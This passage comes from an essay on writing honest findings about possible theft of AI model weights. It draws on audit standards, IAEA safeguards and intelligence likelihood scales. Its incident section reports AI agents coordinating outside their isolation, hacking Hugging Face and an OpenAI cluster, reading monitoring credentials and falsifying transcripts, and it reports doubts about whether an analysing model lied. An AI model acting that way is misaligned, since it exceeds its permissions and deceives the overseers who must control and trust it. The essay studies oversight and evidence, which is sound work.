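- A qualified conclusion, which applies "except for" the part that the auditor couldn't check.
- A disclaimer, in which the auditor explains what was missing and gives no conclusion.
- Withdrawal from the work, where the law allows it.

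The choice between a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer depends on whether the possible effects are "pervasive", for instance because they could involve a substantial proportion of what the auditor is checking. In the calculation for Atlas, partners' copies and unknown paths together accounted for 42 percent of likely thefts after an empty result. That is too much to exclude with an "except for" qualification, so a disclaimer seems right for the claim that nobody took the weights.

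The reviewer may still be able to reach a conclusion on a narrower claim. ISAE 3000 lets auditors give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each at its own level of assurance. The reviewer might give reasonable assurance that no unapproved account read Atlas through the storage service in March, limited assurance about the serving machines, and no conclusion about the partners.

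The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* bars an auditor from accepting a job as an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer, meaning the auditor could not give a conclusion, unless the law requires the auditor to accept. This stops a client from withholding important records and then advertising that it has had an audit. A developer that offers a reviewer one storage log and a summary of the others is proposing a similar arrangement.

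The wording of an auditor's conclusion gives little idea of how strong the evidence is. Auditors don't ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance, so "nothing has come to our attention" could follow a search that would have caught nine thefts in ten or one that would have caught only four in ten. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring a limited-assurance report to say that its assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been, and to describe the work, usually in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does. A reader who skips to the conclusion will miss both the caveat and the description.

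### Declared and undeclared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Most states have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The inspectors have to determine whether the declared material is still where it should be and whether the state has any that it didn't declare.

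The IAEA keeps the answers separate. If inspectors can answer only the first question, the agency concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material did, it also needs what the IAEA (2025) describes as "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". The IAEA reports these results for 2024:

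| Conclusion | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 92 |
| A conclusion only about the facilities or material under safeguards, for states with special agreements | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

Of the 92 states in the second row, 31 had not brought into force an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The other 61 had one, but the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. Even when a state grants this access, the IAEA doesn't conclude from a lack of indications that the state has no undeclared material until inspectors have used the access and the evaluation is finished.

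A developer's list of access paths is like a state's declaration. If a reviewer checks the logs for every listed path and finds nothing suspicious, that supports a conclusion about those paths. A conclusion about the weights as a whole also requires a search for unlisted copies and paths. Five of the eight states with special agreements are the recognized nuclear powers, and the conclusion for them covers only "selected facilities". A reviewer's conclusion would be similarly limited if the developer chose which systems to show.

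The 15 states without a conclusion have an old kind of agreement meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA says this agreement suspends the state's duty to provide an initial report on its material and the agency's right to carry out verification. The IAEA stopped drawing conclusions about these states because it had no sound basis for one, though they may well have nothing to hide. An outside evaluator that says it never kept a copy of Atlas, and so has no logs to show, is in a similar position.

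The IAEA also withholds conclusions when a state stops cooperating. The UK government (2026), in a joint statement with three other countries, said that Iran had continued to prevent inspections everywhere except the Bushehr power plant. As a result, the agency couldn't draw a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran had told the agency that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable (IAEA, 2026), but that explanation, even if valid, doesn't establish where the uranium is.

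Cooperation doesn't guarantee a good result either. The EU commended the IAEA for continuing to work with the Ukrainian authorities, but regretted that the agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine. Similarly, a developer that has lost its logs through no fault of its own should expect that a reviewer can report its full cooperation and still decline to conclude that its weights are safe.

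Unlike stealing uranium, copying weights doesn't reduce the stock. If someone steals 10 kilograms of uranium, the stock is 10 kilograms short, and inspectors can still measure what remains after a long absence. The IAEA (2026) warns that the longer it can't verify Iran's stocks, the greater the risk that it can't give assurance about them, but inspectors can recover some of that knowledge when they return. Somebody who copies Atlas leaves all 128 files in place, so a later count will find nothing missing. If the access and egress records for March are gone, the reviewer has lost the best evidence about that month. Conclusions about declared weights are therefore harder to support than conclusions about declared uranium, even though the developer knows exactly which files it has.

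### Assurance levels for AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose bringing independent auditing to the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would get secure access to confidential information and check the companies' safety and security claims, including those about model theft. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit can justify. Here is one way to apply them to Atlas:

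| Level | How the audit works | What a reviewer might be able to say about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Whether the logs that the developer supplied contain suspicious reads |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Whether those logs agree with other evidence, such as egress records, across the developer's own systems |
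| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; not yet feasible | Whether the list of paths and the logging hold up when the reviewer tests them independently |
| AAL-4 | Able to rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | That the developer is not hiding a theft it knows about |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, a reviewer of Atlas would have little basis for conclusions about paths the developer left out. AAL-2 should help because it covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the entire organization. Treating the storage log as though it covered every copy of Atlas would be such an error.

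Even AAL-4 would not prove that the weights are safe. It rules out deception by the developer, but a competent thief deceives the developer too, so the developer could honestly report that nothing was stolen and be wrong. OpenAI's staff, for example, were not hiding the checkpoint that turned up six days late, because they had not yet found it.

Under the proposal, each audit finding should also state the assumptions it depends on, and should lapse automatically if one of them stops being true. Suppose a reviewer cleared Atlas in January 2026 after searching the previous year's sign-ins in Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps. When Microsoft disclosed in March that some sign-in entries had failed to reach the product for nine months, the finding should have lapsed until somebody repeated the search in the original records.

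An auditor who can inspect the systems that hold the weights is one more person a thief could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. This is probably enough for a log review, because the reviewer needs to query the raw entries and run tests but doesn't need to read the weights.

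### When a developer has to report a theft

Two sets of rules for AI developers mention stolen weights directly. Both may have changed since the versions described here, so developers should check the current texts before relying on them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it commit to reporting serious incidents involving their most capable models. These include serious cybersecurity breaches in which someone exfiltrates the weights or the model exfiltrates itself. The developer should send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough to require a report, even without proof.

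California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, is binding but much narrower on this point. Even if a developer is certain that a frontier model's weights were stolen, the theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Under either text, a lack of evidence mainly prevents a duty to report from arising, rather than ending an existing one. If Atlas's developer finds nothing in its March logs and has no other reason for suspicion, it has nothing to report, whether its search would have caught nine thefts in ten or none. A developer that logs very little will therefore seldom have to disclose anything unless somebody else finds the stolen copy, and improving its logging would make it more likely to discover something it must disclose.

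The EU code and SB 53 would apply differently to the unapproved contractor who read 40 files. Under the EU code, the developer would have to ask whether the unexplained reads make exfiltration reasonably likely, and weak egress records would make that possibility harder to dismiss. Under SB 53, the developer could confirm that the contractor had sold the files to a competitor and still have no critical safety incident to report.

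## How to write the finding

A reviewer who has searched Atlas's logs and found nothing suspicious still has to write that down, and most readers will never see anything else. To judge what the empty result is worth, they need to know:

1. which copies of the weights the review covered, and the smallest theft the reviewer looked for;
2. the first and last dates covered;
3. which access paths the review covered and which it didn't;
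4. every gap in the logging, with its length and cause;
5. who selected the records, and what the reviewer asked for but didn't get;
6. what the search was, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it;
7. what share of thefts the search would have caught, and how the reviewer knows;
8. the residual doubt;
9. what further evidence would reduce that doubt most.

Reviewers easily forget to say who selected the records, though an export that the developer prepared may not be the whole log.

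### Three versions of one finding

Suppose the reviewer covered Atlas's paths as unevenly as in the earlier calculation, in which the review would have missed 59 percent of thefts. An overstated finding might read:

> We reviewed the access logs for March 2026 and can confirm that nobody stole the weights of Atlas.

An empty one might read:

> In the information available to us, we found no evidence that anyone stole Atlas's weights. No review can completely rule out undetected activity.

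An accurate one is longer:

> We looked for thefts of a full copy of Atlas between 1 and 31 March 2026 and found no sign of one. We searched all recorded reads from main storage. On the backups and the machines that serve customers, only about half of reads leave a record, and we searched those. We asked for the partners' logs but did not get them, so we did not cover their copies. We also did not cover any path missing from the developer's list. The storage log has an unexplained gap of 14 minutes on 19 March, long enough to copy about half the model. The developer selected and exported the records, and we could not query the original system. Software scored every recorded load of the model, and two engineers checked each load that scored above a threshold the developer had fixed on 1 March. They found an explanation for all of them, though one rests only on the account owner's word. The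 same search found 16 of 20 thefts that a red team staged from main storage. We estimate that the review would have missed 59 percent of thefts, or between 42 and 91 percent on other reasonable assumptions. It would have missed every theft of a partner's copy. For a reader who thought beforehand that the chance of theft was 2 percent, the review lowers it to about 1.2 percent. Records of outgoing traffic and of physical drives, from both the developer and its partners, would reduce this doubt most.

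Writing that nobody stole Atlas's weights overstates the finding even if it is true, because the reviewer doesn't know that. A reviewer can confirm that an entry is in the log, but the logs don't cover every path by which someone could have stolen the weights.

A reader can't use the empty version to tell a good review from a bad one, because it would be just as true if the reviewer had searched only one day's entries. The caveat in its second sentence doesn't help, because it applies equally to every review.

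Other people can check the accurate version for mistakes. A partner might reply that it did send its logs, or the red team might say that its staged thefts were too easy. The reader also learns that the review was rather weak, which neither of the other versions reveals.

The accurate version is too long for a headline, and a developer's press release will probably quote only one sentence of it. The reviewer should write that sentence rather than let the developer choose one. It might read, "We found no sign of theft from Atlas's main storage in March, but we would have missed most thefts by other routes."

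### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies often have to report conclusions drawn from incomplete evidence. Their standard for written analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), gives seven levels of likelihood, each with a range of probabilities:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
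| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how well supported a judgement is, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and the soundness of the reasoning. Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. If a reviewer writes "we have low confidence that theft is very unlikely", some readers will think theft is fairly likely.

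Two reviewers can report the same likelihood of theft with very different confidence. One puts the chance at 2 percent without opening the log. The other starts at 20 percent because of a known break-in, then finds nothing in a review that would have caught nine thefts in ten, which lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent. Both can call the chance of theft remote, but the second reviewer has more reason for confidence, having already looked for most of the facts that would change the estimate. The first reviewer's figure is a guess that one new fact could overturn.

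For Atlas, the reviewer could write, "The chance that someone stole a full copy in March is remote. We have low confidence in this judgement because we had no records from the partners and the starting estimate of 2 percent is not based on data." The word "remote" covers both the 2 percent estimate from before the review and the 1.2 percent estimate after it, so a reader who sees only that word can't tell how little the review changed the estimate.

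The scale is also too coarse at the low end. A 5 percent chance that a competitor or a hostile government has the model is much more serious than a 1 percent chance, and a 0.2 percent chance isn't on the scale. So reviewers should give the number alongside the word.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research wrote something close to an accurate finding in August 2026, although it was not about weight theft. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

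OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior. OpenAI requested one of them and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigators list these exclusions, so nobody should cite their work as evidence that the weights are safe.

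The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. For the first two days, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set would contain mostly attackers, so it would be a poor guide to how many agents had stayed out of the attack. The investigators described what was missing from the records in their second draft, and OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They could ask for more records but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

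Wijk and colleagues also estimated how complete the records were:

| What they wanted to see | How much of it they think they had | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' unapproved messages through OpenAI's internal software store | At least 95% | OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators thought plausible but didn't check carefully |
| The agents responsible for activity on the main message board | Well over 95% | They picked 100 messages at random and looked for each one in the transcripts |
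| Those agents' activity on the board | A bit over 90% | Most transcripts had small parts missing |
| Messages sent through outside services | Not measured, but they think only a small minority of messages went this way | Scans of the transcripts |

The test with 100 messages takes little work, and a reviewer of access logs could copy it by picking 100 known loads of Atlas from the job schedule and looking for each one in the log. Even if all 100 are there, up to about 3 percent of loads could still be missing, at the 95 percent confidence level. The investigators drew their 100 messages from the main board, so the sample couldn't reveal agents who had communicated only somewhere else. Similarly, a sample from the job schedule couldn't show whether the log records loads that nobody scheduled.

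Wijk and colleagues' "cannot rule it out" is much better than the caveat in the empty finding. Agents might have edited or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators call this unlikely because they saw agents try but never saw one succeed, and because the agents had little reason to. They still have doubts because agents had gained administrator access by 19 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from that later break-in. A reader learns how likely the problem is, why, and which records would settle it. The investigators also disclose that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

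The weakest part of the evidence is probably the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only some of it. It once left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. The investigators write that they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

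They don't estimate how often it would have missed something important. They could have done so by hiding a few known examples among the transcripts, though they had little time. Reviewing access logs is easier because ordinary software can count reads and compare accounts, leaving only the unexplained loads for people or AI systems to judge.

OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. According to a statement on the first page, it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Those notes usually describe what is missing. This is sensible for a report on weights, where some details will have to stay secret.

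### "Confirmed" and "found no evidence"

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. In July, agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version. OpenAI writes that it "confirmed" the replacement but "found no evidence" that any other program had run the false version.

The choice of verbs is correct. OpenAI could confirm the replacement because it appeared in records, whereas the second statement reports only that a search found nothing. But OpenAI doesn't say there which logs it searched, for which dates, or whether they would have recorded another program running the false version. Without those details, the second statement has the same fault as the empty finding about Atlas.

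Elsewhere the technical report is less careful. The introduction states that the agents' activity "had no impact" on customer data, without describing the search behind the claim. The agents had also taken over software belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and the introduction quotes Modal as having confirmed that its platform was "not compromised in any way". Both claims may be true, but they state an absence as if it had been observed directly, and a reader should ask what each company checked.

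Some of the earlier wording was better. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had identified no other activity as serious "based on our review to date", so readers knew the search was still going on. When Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, it added that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Readers could therefore treat the question about customers as open.

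### Did the weights leave OpenAI in July 2026?

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, people in the industry asked it for more information. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

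A blog post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, made the more specific demand that OpenAI demonstrate that the model hadn't copied itself onto someone else's computer. The writer concedes that such copying "doesn't seem all that likely", but argues that every time a model escapes, the developer should have to provide evidence against it that would convince independent experts.

OpenAI's main statements on the incident cover what it did with its own copies of the weights after it discovered the incident, but don't address whether another copy had already left. In the update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted access to it. In the technical report, it described locking down the weights of the whole model family. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day as the report,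 mentions quarantining the weights and promises tighter control over access to weights in general.

OpenAI may have answered the question elsewhere, and not finding an answer in three documents isn't strong evidence that it hasn't. But a reader would expect the answer to be in the technical report, and even after that report was published, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

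Two facts suggest that no copy of the weights got out. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and a copy of their own weights wouldn't have helped. Also, the larger of the two stolen files whose sizes OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, while Atlas is two terabytes, about 2,700 times larger. A commenter under the blog post argues that anybody with enough memory to run such a model would notice it running, but this is less convincing because a copy that isn't running needs only disk space.

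Agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these secrets would have opened the storage that held model weights, or whether anyone could have used the monitoring credentials to interfere with the logs.

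An outsider could reasonably say there is a remote chance that a copy of the weights left OpenAI, but only with low confidence, because OpenAI's three statements don't describe a search for one. OpenAI could raise that confidence by publishing a finding that covers every checkpoint in the family, including the one that was found late. The period covered should start no later than 26 May, when agents first used the software store to reach the internet, and end on 29 July, when OpenAI shut down that last checkpoint. For those 64 days, readers would need to know whether the storage logged reads of the weights, what the 956 secrets gave access to, and how much data left through the routes the agents had opened.

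### Objections to a candid finding

Developers and reviewers have several reasons to prefer the empty version.

If the reviewer states publicly that nobody logs reads of the partners' copies, a thief can learn which copy to steal. This is a good reason to write two versions of the finding. The developer, its board and any regulator should get the full one. In the public one, the reviewer can give the size of the gap without its location: "If there was a theft, there is a 42 percent chance that it used a path we couldn't examine." The reviewer should also tell readers that a fuller version exists and whether the missing details would change the conclusion. METR and Redwood did something similar when they quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning word for word in their private report to OpenAI, which allowed thirty in the public one.

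Keeping a logging gap secret protects the weights less than it seems to, because well-placed thieves may already know which paths have no logs. The developer should close the gap soon and then let the reviewer publish it.

"59 percent" can look like a measurement, though much of it is guesswork. But a reviewer who writes that theft is "unlikely" is also estimating a probability, and readers will each put their own figure on the word. It is better to give the range and to separate measurements, such as the 16 of 20 staged thefts, from assumptions, such as how often thieves would use a partner's copy.

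The complaint is right when no one has staged a theft or tested which paths create log entries. Readers then learn nothing from a range of 5 to 95 percent, and the reviewer should list what the search didn't cover instead. Wijk and colleagues gave percentages where they had traced messages, but said only that agents were "unlikely" to have altered the board.

Caveats can also sound like accusations. A journalist may turn "we could not rule out a theft from the partners' copies" into "AI company's weights may have been stolen", and the developer will feel punished for being open. Reviewers can reduce this risk by including the same nine items in every finding, as auditors include a standard caveat in every report that gives limited assurance. Readers then have less reason to take a list of uncovered paths as a sign that the reviewer suspects the developer. Explaining each gap also helps. If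 a finding says only "we did not receive the partner's logs", readers may imagine a refusal, so it is better to give the reason, such as "the partner deletes its logs after 90 days".

If the developer refused to provide records, the reviewer should say so, even though it may well read as an accusation. Readers need to know because the developer may have withheld the records to hide what they show.

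The hardest objection to answer is that developers will stop inviting candid reviewers. No law required OpenAI to let METR and Redwood in. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive claims.

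A slightly gentler report is probably better than no report. But the reviewer and the developer should agree before the work begins on which parts are negotiable. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI at the outset that they could publish the general scope and terms of the engagement. For a log review, the agreement should protect all nine items on the list and leave only the tone and the secret details negotiable. A developer that won't accept those terms can still hire a reviewer and announce that the reviewer found no evidence of theft, but readers should give that announcement no more weight than the empty finding about Atlas.

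Being candid about gaps in the evidence can also get a reviewer more access. OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts after the investigators wrote down what the smaller set lacked. If their second draft had said only that they found no evidence of anything further, OpenAI would have had less reason to invite them back.
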